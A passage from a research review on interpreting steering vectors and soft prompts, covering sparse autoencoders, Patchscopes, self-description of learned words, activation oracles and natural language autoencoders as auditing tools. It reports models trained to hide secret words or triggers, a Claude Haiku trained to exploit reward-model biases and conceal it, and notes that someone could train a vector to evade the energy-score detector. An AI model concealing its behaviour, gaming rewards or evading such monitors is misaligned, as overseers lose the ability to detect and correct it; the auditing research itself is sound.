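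Several decompositions can fit the same data, just as the vectors themselves may not be identifiable. Hiramatsu and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors is largest. Its components were more consistent than the SAE's in five of eight comparisons, but they had different meanings, and removing its rejection direction from the vector for Qwen's layer 13 raised the score only to 0.107. Language models supplied the names, the checks and the consistency measure, and the study had no human ratings to compare them with.

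The method can't decompose a single optimised vector, because the SAE has to be trained on thousands of differences. But one can name any direction by steering with it, and steering again on new instructions would show whether the name still fits.

### Inside vectors trained by reinforcement learning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what optimised steering vectors do, and it does so without an SAE. The researchers trained one vector at a time on maths problems with checkable answers. Each vector started at zero and was added to the hidden states at one layer. On six maths benchmarks, a Qwen model specialised in maths averaged 14.3 per cent before training and 43.8 per cent after full retraining. With a single trained vector at the last layer, it averaged 29.4 per cent, and with the best single vectors in the middle layers,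 about 40 per cent.

The last-layer vector is the easiest to read, because only the output layer follows it. Under the logit lens, it was closest to the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, and it changed probabilities most at the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model the corresponding word was "Step", although the vector's gain was smaller and its highest similarity to any token was only 0.12. When the model always chose the most probable token, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, possibly because the vector also disturbs every later word.

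"Start the answer with 'To'" is about as good as a reading gets. It is short and predicts the behaviour, and the test replaces the vector with the text. But the reading leaves a quarter of the gain unexplained.

Sinii and colleagues also took the vector from one layer earlier and inserted it at different points within the final layer to see which parts of that layer mattered. In Qwen, more than half of the gain remained when the vector bypassed the attention mechanism, so a large part of the effect comes from the network that processes each position separately. The vector still promoted "To", but it also favoured words about the process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in code.

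The middle-layer vectors work best and are the hardest to explain. Their effect spreads out as it passes through the later layers and ends up almost at right angles to the vectors trained for those layers, so they are not just an earlier way of making the model start with "To". For two of the middle layers, Sinii and colleagues trained second vectors that had to be at right angles to the originals. Neither performed as well, so the direction evidently matters there, even if it isn't strictly unique.

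### Reconstruction error as a warning sign

An SAE provides one check on itself, because one can compare its reconstruction with the input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested whether a poor reconstruction reveals unusual input. They trained a small GPT-2 on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, trained SAEs on its hidden states, and then added typos to the stories. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 per cent more features became active. The reconstruction error also rose, and they combined the two signs in an "energy score":

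F(a) = ‖a − â‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature that is active on half the examples adds nothing to the second term. With natural logarithms, a feature that is active on 1 per cent of them adds about 4.6 for each unit of activation, so rare features raise the score most.

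The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. When 20 per cent of the words had typos, a randomly chosen altered sample scored higher than a clean one 81.5 per cent of the time. With typos in 80 per cent of the words, this rose to 99.9 per cent. At that level, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average flagged 99.8 per cent of altered samples and 2.3 per cent of clean ones.

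Subtler differences are harder to detect. A classifier separated successful from unsuccessful attempts to bypass Llama's safety training with 67.8 per cent accuracy, using only the number of extra active features. The clean and altered stories also overlapped more in Llama, which had probably seen many typos in training. The method needs an SAE trained with the penalty on activations, because other types fix the number of active features in advance.

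All these inputs were text, so the results don't show how well the score detects constructed vectors. The score seems worth computing for the hidden states that follow a soft prompt, with ordinary prompts for the same task as a baseline. For a steering vector on its own, one should divide the error by the vector's squared length. If an SAE returned all zeros for a vector of length 5, the whole vector would be lost, but the squared error would be only 25, which is tiny compared with the squared length of a hidden state of length 200 (40,000).

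A high energy score is a good reason to distrust the feature labels, but a low score doesn't make them right. If a vector suppresses feature 14004 and the SAE activates feature 3517 instead, the reconstruction can be fairly close while the description is wrong. Someone who wanted to hide a vector's effect could add the energy score to the training loss, much as Khashabi and colleagues added a distance term to keep their soft prompts close to misleading texts.

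## Asking the model to describe its own vector

An SAE's features still need labels from people or another model. A more direct approach is to ask the model that responds to the vector to describe it. The model can evidently turn the vector into behaviour, and it can also describe tasks and define words, so it may be able to describe its interpretation of the vector. The vector doesn't have to resemble a word or come from a text. But the approach assumes that a model that responds to a vector can also describe it, which is not always true.

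### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

Patching normally tests whether a model uses a hidden state. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use it to translate the state into text:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save the hidden state h at one position and layer.
2. If necessary, transform h with a function f, for example to fit a different model.
3. Run a model on a second prompt, the target prompt, which contains a placeholder such as "x".
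4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's hidden state with f(h), and let the model continue writing.

The target prompt determines the question. "The largest city in x" prompts the model for a fact about x, while a list of names with short descriptions, ending in "x", prompts it to describe who or what x is. The logit lens is the special case in which h goes into the last layer and f leaves it unchanged.

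Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and had it describe its hidden state at the last word. The model described the state from the first two layers as a country in the United Kingdom, from the fourth and fifth as a royal title, and from the sixth as Diana herself. Over these layers, the state at "Wales" gradually came to include information from the words before it.

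In a comparison on 12 kinds of fact, this method was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six and less accurate on one. For a company's chief executive, it was 48 per cent accurate and the probe was 5 per cent accurate. But the comparison favoured this method, which succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of text for any choice of target layer. The probe had one attempt, and half of the kinds of fact had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing it.

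The layers after the patch can also add information that the state did not contain. If a state holds only the identity of the United States, the model can still complete "The largest city in x" from its own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of these later layers.

### Descriptions of soft prompts

InSPEcT, the method of Ramati and colleagues, applies the same procedure to a whole soft prompt. It runs the model on the soft prompt's n vectors and copies their hidden states at one layer into n placeholders at the end of a target prompt. The placeholders follow descriptions of other tasks, such as "Determine who is the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe". If the model treats the soft prompt as a task, it should continue the list with a description of that task.

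Ramati and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the five classification tasks from *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained 12 soft prompts per task, three at each length of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved intermediate versions during training. For each version, they used three target prompts to elicit descriptions and computed two scores. Class Rate is the share of the task's answer labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the description shares with the most similar of 8 to 10 reference descriptions, ignoring common words such as "the".

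The best descriptions had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 to 0.9 and named every label. One description, for film reviews, was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Scores rose with the accuracy and length of the soft prompt. In Llama 3, however, they fell slightly for the most accurate prompts, probably because some of these had only seven vectors. Ramati and colleagues left TREC out of the results because its prompts had low accuracy and their descriptions were poor. The reported scores therefore cover only tasks on which prompt tuning worked reasonably well.

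Both scores reward the right words, which the model might produce without reading the task from the vectors. Prompt tuning makes the answer labels more probable, so the copied states may just make the model more likely to write "positive" and "negative". The model can guess from these two labels that the task is about sentiment, and the examples in the target prompt supply the format. A useful control would give the model only the labels, as text, and score its description. Class Rate also ignores extra labels. One description for AGNews listed all four topics but added politics.

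The descriptions can also omit grades. SST-5 has five, but the descriptions often named only "good", "neutral" and "bad". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts may not have captured the full range. But with these prompts, the model labelled 43 per cent of the "terrible" reviews "terrible", so it was using a grade that the descriptions omitted.

Ramati and colleagues do not offer the descriptions as replacements for the soft prompts, and they concede that the descriptions don't necessarily make the model answer with the right labels. InSPEcT also gave weak results in a later comparison.

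### A test for hidden biases

A description would be most valuable to an auditor if it revealed something the prompt's maker had not intended. Ramati and colleagues tested for this with SNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI contains *spurious cues*, words associated with one answer for reasons unrelated to logic. For example, "outside" is associated with the answer that the second sentence follows from the first.

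They trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors each, saved them over eight rounds of training, and asked the model which features the task used for each label. They then counted how often the answers contained the five words known to be the strongest cues for each label. These words became more frequent from the start of training, while common words and randomly chosen words became slightly less frequent.

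The bias for a cue was the percentage of examples containing it for which the model predicted the associated label, minus the percentage that actually had that label. If 65 per cent of the examples with "outside" had the label and the model predicted it for 70 per cent, the bias was 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive for cues that appeared in a description and centred around zero for cues that didn't. A sign test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

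This p-value measures how improbable the difference would be by chance, not how large it is. It is also probably too small, because a sign test requires independent cases. Ten prompts, eight rounds and 15 words give up to 1,200 combinations, but versions of the same prompt from successive rounds are similar.

Even if the correlation is real, the description may have named the word for some reason other than the prompt using it as a cue. Training might increase both the bias and the model's tendency to write about typical SNLI content. SNLI's sentences are based on photo captions, where people are often outside, so a model could mention "outside" just because it recognised the subject. One could test whether the prompt relies on the word by removing it from the examples and checking whether the predictions change. Ramati and colleagues suggest a different causal test for future work, in which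 one edits a description, turns it back into a soft prompt and measures the effect.

The correlation is enough to make the descriptions useful for screening, because an auditor can test suspicious words first. But the researchers already had a list of cues to look for. Without one, an auditor would have to work out which of the many words in the descriptions were warnings.

### Learned words and plug-in evaluation

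One can also put the vector directly into a question, as if it were a word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did this with learned words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). Hewitt and colleagues had proposed such words in their earlier position paper, where a trained token replaced "ensure".

Researchers trained seven new words for Gemma-3-4B, each for one property of answers, such as brevity or flattery. For each property, a stronger model wrote 2,100 answers, three to each of 700 questions. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make these answers more likely relative to Gemma's usual ones when a question ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. The training data contained no description of the property.

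They then asked Gemma for synonyms or a description of the learned word, a method they call *self-verbalisation*. They checked the result with *plug-in evaluation*, which replaces the learned word in the prompt with the synonym or description. If the answers change in the same way as they did with the learned word, the text reproduces the vector's effect.

The idea for the check came from a case in which Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma falsely claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "absence" and "lack" among the synonyms. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, compared with 1.9 for the learned word. Asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." "Lack" also shortened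 answers from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they seem unrelated to the property but produce it in the model. They then tested all seven words. To get longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions and had Gemini-2.5-Flash summarise the replies as an instruction. The table shows the percentage of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers that each text reproduced.

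| Property | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answer | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

The learned words control the model well. They averaged 101 per cent on the last five properties, whereas ten examples in the prompt, with no learned word, brought Gemma to only 46 per cent. The long descriptions did almost as well as the learned words on average, but that average overstates how well Gemma can describe the words.

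Gemini's summary is not an entirely fair test of Gemma's self-description, because Gemini could observe the behaviour in Gemma's replies as well as read about it. When Hewitt and colleagues asked about the word for frequent use of "like", Gemma explained that such answers focus on individual elements. But many of its replies were full of "like", and Gemini's summary recommended "like" as a filler. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the habit. An observer could notice it in any answers the vector produces, without asking for a description, so a fairer test would compare Gemini's summary with one based on ordinary answers.

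The highest score in the table also belongs to a misleading description. The training answers for "wrong answer" came from a model told to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, but the description tells the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters. A language model rated the answers for wrongness and gave the resulting nonsense 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for the training answers. Plug-in evaluation measures only the property the researchers chose to score, so a description can score highly by producing that property in a different way.

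The synonyms have another problem, which also affected nearest-word readings of soft prompts. The vectors started as the embeddings of "accurate" or "single", and some synonyms describe the starting word rather than the trained one. The word trained for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27 per cent of the gap, only a little less than the first synonym's 36 per cent. The word for single-sentence answers gives better evidence, because it also started from "accurate" but Gemma described its answers as "single, complete sentences".

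### What a machine-only synonym tells a reader

A machine-only synonym turns part of a vector's effect into ordinary text that researchers can use in a model that doesn't accept vectors, as with "lack" and Gemini. It also gives them a prompt to experiment with.

The synonym doesn't tell a reader what the vector does. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer makes it flatter the user, but someone who read that a vector meant "unrivaled" would probably expect excellent answers. To learn what the vector does, the reader would have to run the model and look at its answers, which they could have done with the original vector. The synonym may be worse than no explanation, because it looks like a finding that anyone can understand.

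Conversely, a good description can fail the plug-in test. "Detailed" is a reasonable description of the word for long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter (733 words instead of 778). A reader needs both a description that people understand correctly and evidence that it predicts the vector's effect. There is some evidence that "lack" predicts the effect, but it is hard for people to understand correctly, although one might argue that a "lack answer" suggests an answer with something missing.

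Hewitt and colleagues give a reason to expect such mismatches in their position paper. They argue that models divide the world into different concepts from ours, so even a concept that looks like "sentiment" may differ from what people mean by it. They describe a word trained on the answers that Gemma had rated highest. With this word, asking for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe produced rich, effusive language, while asking for an "extremely not good" one produced a refusal. Gemma rated the two kinds of answer 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. The researchers learned about the concept by comparing answers, without asking Gemma to define it.

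The seven properties in the table all have simple English names, which the researchers knew in advance. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The word succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for five examples in the prompt. Asking the model to describe this concept would be a stronger test of self-verbalisation, because readers would learn something new from a correct description of what makes those answers more probable.

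### Whether a model can describe what it obeys

Experiments with optimised steering vectors test the premise more directly. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained vectors for Gemma 3 12B on examples of a behaviour and then asked the model about that behaviour. One vector made the model consistently choose the riskier of two options, although neither option was labelled as risky, and also made it describe itself as risk-seeking. Another vector, added wherever a code name for a numerical function appeared, let the model describe the function in words and in code.

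In a third task, the model had to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and play safe otherwise. With the vector, it was about 100 per cent accurate on new examples. But it could not report what the vector did, and when Wang and colleagues asked about the trigger, it did worse than it had without the vector. Conventional fine-tuning failed in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to vectors.

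Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can report a behaviour when training finds a concept that the model already uses for many purposes. A direction for "risk", for example, can affect both the model's choices and what it writes about itself. The trigger vector seems to work differently. They have preliminary evidence that it changes which earlier words the last position attends to, so the trigger's own effect can push the answer towards risk. Such a vector would not need to represent the idea of a trigger, so the model would have nothing to describe. This seriously limits auditing, because an auditor would want the model to report a hidden trigger.

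*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models mostly described themselves correctly in other settings. With optimised steering vectors, models described their behaviour correctly in 100 per cent of answers about taking risks and 87 per cent of answers about writing insecure code. In a game where the model has to get a person to say a secret word, they were correct in 66 per cent of answers when the word was "ring" and 61 per cent when it was "spring".

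However, many of the questions included the answer as an option, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety. An auditor can ask such a question only after guessing what the vector might do. A vector that simply made the word "risk" more probable could change both the model's choices and its answers to these questions. Those answers would still be useful to an auditor, but they would not show that the model had examined its own behaviour.

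Bozoukov and colleagues also applied each vector to the questions about the other behaviour. The risk vector made the model report writing insecure code in only about a fifth of answers, and the insecure-code vector made it report risk-taking in about a tenth. They conclude that this self-awareness is specific to each domain. But one would also expect low figures if the reports were accurate, since nobody had trained the risk vector to produce insecure code.

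Related experiments test whether a model notices a vector at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding vectors for 50 ordinary words to a model's hidden states and asking it about an "injected thought". The model sometimes identified the concept. These vectors come from prompts about the words, so they should be easier to recognise than vectors found by gradient descent.

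Counting "yes" answers can be misleading. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a control in which Llama-3.1-8B answered questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" with the same vectors injected. The vectors made "yes" more probable on these questions too, and this general shift explained the whole effect on the question about injected thoughts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) covers 821 concepts in two much larger models and separates the cases where a model that claims to detect something names the right concept, a wrong one or none. This distinction matters for reading vectors because a model that correctly detects an injected vector may still make up the concept it represents.

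The vector can also affect the model's description of it, a problem that a separate tool would not have. The questions to Gemma about the learned words ended with the same request that triggered the trained behaviour, so when Gemma described the "wrong answer" word, it was describing a vector meant to make its answers wrong. A vector trained to make a model conceal something might likewise affect what the model says about that vector.

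Patchscopes allow a different model to write the description, which could reduce this risk. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied hidden states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, the descriptions of people and things generally improved. But copying between models normally requires a learned mapping from one model's hidden states to the other's. If the mapping was trained only on states from ordinary text, it may distort an optimised vector before the second model describes it.

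## Decoders trained to put vectors into words

Ordinary training gives a language model no practice in describing vectors, but researchers can train a copy of the model to do it. Scoring the descriptions is difficult because nobody has a collection of vectors with their correct descriptions. Researchers have used three substitutes: a description of the task they optimised a vector for, answers to questions about the text that produced a hidden state, and how accurately a second model can rebuild a hidden state from its description. A decoder learns to report whatever its training rewards, so the choice of substitute affects what it reports.

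### Translating soft prompts into task descriptions

Kongsomjit and colleagues assumed that a true description of a task is also true of a soft prompt optimised for it, even if the description is incomplete. They trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for thousands of tasks, using a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained a second copy of Llama to write each task's description from the vectors.

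One version of this translator handles only classification. A language model generated 5,500 small datasets for it, each with five related labels (such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula") and 100 sentences per label. The description is the list of labels. On soft prompts held out from training, the translator recovered 80 per cent of the labels on average. InSPEcT, which copies a soft prompt's hidden states into another prompt, recovered none.

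That zero makes InSPEcT look worse than it is. Its output depends heavily on which layer the states come from and which layer they go into. Trying all 1,024 combinations on every dataset would have taken about 95 days, so Kongsomjit and colleagues chose one combination using a small part of the data and kept it throughout. They ran the full search on the five tasks from the original InSPEcT experiments. In that search, InSPEcT found every label for three tasks, 60 per cent for SST-5 and 16 per cent for TREC. The translator found every label for four tasks and 83 per cent for TREC, so it is still better, but by much less.

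Related labels are also easier for the translator to get right, because a translator that recovered only "piano" from the vectors could guess "violin" and "guitar". For one soft prompt, it listed all five correct instruments but also harp, cello and banjo. Such extra labels do not lower the share of correct labels found. One could measure how much guessing contributes by giving a language model one correct label and counting how many of the others it names.

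The other version of the translator handles general tasks, such as summarising or writing questions. It was trained on 539 tasks, each with several paraphrases of its written instructions. On 96 new tasks, its texts overlapped with the true instructions more than InSPEcT's did (ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest shared sequence of words, was 0.238 against 0.143). Some texts were almost exactly right and others were completely wrong. For example, one wrong text described the soft prompt for SST-5, a task of grading film reviews, as sorting messages into invitations, retweets and other information.

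Kongsomjit and colleagues tested whether the texts were more than plausible by giving them to Llama in place of the vectors. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 for overlap with the correct outputs, and the texts scored 0.22, or 32 per cent of that. For each task, the researchers had sampled ten texts and kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples. Without this selection, the texts scored 0.18. InSPEcT's texts reached 13 per cent of the soft prompts' score.

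The true instructions did hardly better than this 32 per cent. In a check on the training tasks, they scored 0.236, so even a perfect translation into a task description would recover only about a third of a soft prompt's performance. The rest must come from something missing from the instructions, perhaps the expected answer format or shortcuts in the data.

Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that the task description is a stand-in for the unknown content of the soft prompt, and that their translator learns what a task is but not how the vectors solve it. This is a serious gap for an auditor. In the example of the biased prompt for ranking job applications, the translator could output "rank these applications" and be correct by the standard of its training. No description in its training data mentions a hidden bias, so it was not trained to report one.

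### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a decoder that answers questions about hidden states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on an earlier method, LatentQA, by training the decoder on a wider range of questions. The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study (the target model). Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders. At each placeholder, the researchers add one hidden state from the target model to the oracle's own hidden state in the first layer.

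The correct answers for training come from the text behind the hidden states. Anthropic's summary of the work describes three kinds of training data:

- The target model has an instruction to act like a pirate, for example. The oracle answers questions about how it will behave, and a model that can read the instruction supplies the correct answers.
- The oracle answers yes/no questions about a text, such as whether it expresses a positive sentiment.
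- The oracle predicts the words just before or after the position of the hidden state. This needs no labels, so the researchers could use large amounts of text.

They then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to have a secret. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a word such as "tree" but never says it. The oracle receives the hidden state at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the question "What is the secret word?" Two other tasks also involve knowledge that a model was trained to withhold. In the fourth task, a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject misbehaves more generally, and the oracle has to identify that subject.

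The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks, all but the one in which ordinary prompts can get the model to reveal its secret. Their answers weren't necessarily detailed. On the fourth task, a score of 2 out of 5 counts as good because it means that the oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning data. Still, the oracles had learned only from the original models and had to interpret hidden states from models with changed weights.

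Anthropic's summary also warns that an oracle can make inferences that the target model has not made. For example, the target model might represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict nationality could combine those facts itself and wrongly report that the target model represents the user as Irish.

### Natural language autoencoders

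A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs neither questions nor correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It consists of two copies of the target model. The verbaliser V turns a hidden state h into an explanation z, and the reconstructor R turns z back into a vector. Training minimises

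average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z written by V from h

The training works as follows:

1. The researchers scale h to a standard length and insert it into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's embedding.
2. The verbaliser writes several explanations, each under 500 tokens long.
3. The reconstructor reads each explanation and produces a vector. A gradient step moves this vector closer to h.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the explanations that gave the smallest errors.

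This objective does not require an explanation to be readable or true. When the researchers started from unprepared copies of the target model, the verbaliser produced nonsense because it had never received a hidden state from a later layer in place of an embedding. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the texts the hidden states came from. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted through the later training.

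They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training on the summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to 0.6 to 0.8. An explanation therefore loses 20 to 40 per cent of the variation between hidden states.

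The most convincing result came from a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the suspicion independently of the NLA.

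Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented research paper. From these documents, Haiku learned that the models used to score answers in training have 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. A language model acting as an automated auditor won if it discovered that Haiku's odd behaviours all came from exploiting known biases in the scoring models.

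Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from a layer two thirds of the way up mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the motive.

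Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out several limits. Explanations often contain false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For example, when Claude was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and a claim that recurs at several positions is more likely to be true. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each hidden state takes about 500 tokens to describe. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

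### Reading the vector or guessing from the text

A decoder could correctly answer questions about a hidden state by inferring the text that produced it and drawing on general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with LatentQA and Patchscopes. They asked about simple facts, such as a country's currency, and compared both methods with a model that received the original text instead of hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA decoder and the text-only model both averaged 64 per cent, and Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. With a Ministral model, the text-only model did better than either method.

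They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. With hidden states from all positions, this method did about as well as the LatentQA decoder on most kinds of fact. These tests therefore can't show whether a decoder reads the model's knowledge or recovers the model's input text.

Li and colleagues also ran a harder test, using facts that only the target model had been trained on. They fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people, with attributes such as a country and a favourite food, and asked the decoders about these people. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with each name. They shuffled the attributes in a second version and made them up in a third. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six attributes.

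| Facts | Who had learned them | LatentQA decoder (%) | Patchscopes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical attributes | Target model | 33 | 23 |
| Shuffled attributes | Target model | 4 | 12 |
| Invented attributes | Target model | 0 | 0 |
| Invented attributes, larger set | Target model and decoder | 24 | 35 |
| Invented attributes, larger set | Decoder only | 27 | 37 |

The decoders did best when they could guess from a name and worst when guessing was useless. The most damaging results are in the last two rows, where both decoders did slightly better when the target model knew nothing about the invented people, even though a faithful reading was then impossible. Each attribute in the larger set had at most ten possible values, so random guessing would be right at least 10 per cent of the time.

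A weakness of the test is that the facts may have been in the target model's weights but not clearly present in the hidden states that the decoders received. A linear probe trained on the states from the larger set averaged only 25 per cent, about the same as the LatentQA decoder. So the low scores show that the decoders didn't report the target model's knowledge, but they don't show that this knowledge was easy to read from the states.

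The Taboo results are the best reply to this critique, because the secret word is in the fine-tuned weights, which the decoder has never seen. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this by applying NLA verbalisers trained on four original models to twelve fine-tuned versions that concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Hints in the conversation could make the word guessable at some positions, so these results still need a comparison with a model that reads only the conversation.

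The auditing game is a weaker reply because the researchers made the NLA from copies of the fine-tuned Haiku, so the verbaliser started with the same hidden knowledge as its target. When an explanation mentions scoring biases, the verbaliser may have read this from the hidden state or supplied it from its own weights. The difference hardly matters when auditing the whole model, since the knowledge belongs to the model either way, but it does matter when trying to find out what one particular vector contains.

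Guessing also makes oracles hard to use and evaluate. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by around 10 per cent. One oracle, asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, invented a story about memorable brand names. The researchers used a single, narrow set of training questions, which probably made the problem worse. They found that false answers from oracles are harder to spot than those from NLAs, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would be.

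*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the standard training data. It proposes better questions, hidden states from several layers and positions, text written by the target model itself, and a stronger signal from the inserted vectors. It also notes that a decoder can perform as well by recovering the surrounding text as by truly reading the vector, which makes progress hard to measure.

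### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA training seems to avoid this problem, because an explanation has to contain enough information to rebuild the hidden state. But an explanation can identify a vector without describing it correctly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether an explanation is enough to identify the vector.

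A reconstructor can return the right vector from a false explanation. If a verbaliser writes "a text about King Jungjong" whenever the hidden state comes from a text about Korean history, the reconstructor learns to associate that phrase with Korean history, even if the text never mentions the king. Real NLAs make this kind of error. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA's explanation named a particular collection that the text did not mention.

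Identifying a vector also takes little information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early autoencoder by Chalnev whose explanations identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Choosing one of 1,000 takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits, so ten yes/no statements could be enough. The statements wouldn't have to be true as long as the autoencoder's two models used them consistently. Linear probes still classified the same hidden states better than the explanations did.

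Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one form of private code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the models were not relying on unusual wording. But all three changes would leave a false claim such as "King Jungjong" in place, so this test doesn't show that the explanations are true. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, which is better evidence that truth plays some part. The effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

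Their strongest reply is an intervention. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the explanation so that it described a mouse, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors served as a steering vector:

v = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

Adding the vector made Claude end the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation gave a vector that made Claude more likely to answer with an odd number. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so the vector did more than promote a word from the explanation. However, the setting is artificial, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce Claude's original behaviour through the public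 version of the model.

These interventions test one statement at a time, which is what an auditor needs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users mainly judge NLAs by a single reconstruction score, and examines what this score implies about the individual claims in an explanation. It also compares each reconstruction with hidden states that don't belong to it, because states from unrelated texts can be quite similar. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their tests improved early in training, but that some auditing results could get worse with longer training. They reduced the number of false claims by changing the method instead.

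### Giving these decoders constructed vectors

Oracles and NLAs learn from hidden states that a model computes from text. There appear to be no published tests of either kind of decoder on soft prompts, blends of word embeddings or steering vectors found by gradient descent. The closest tests used vectors that researchers had computed from ordinary hidden states.

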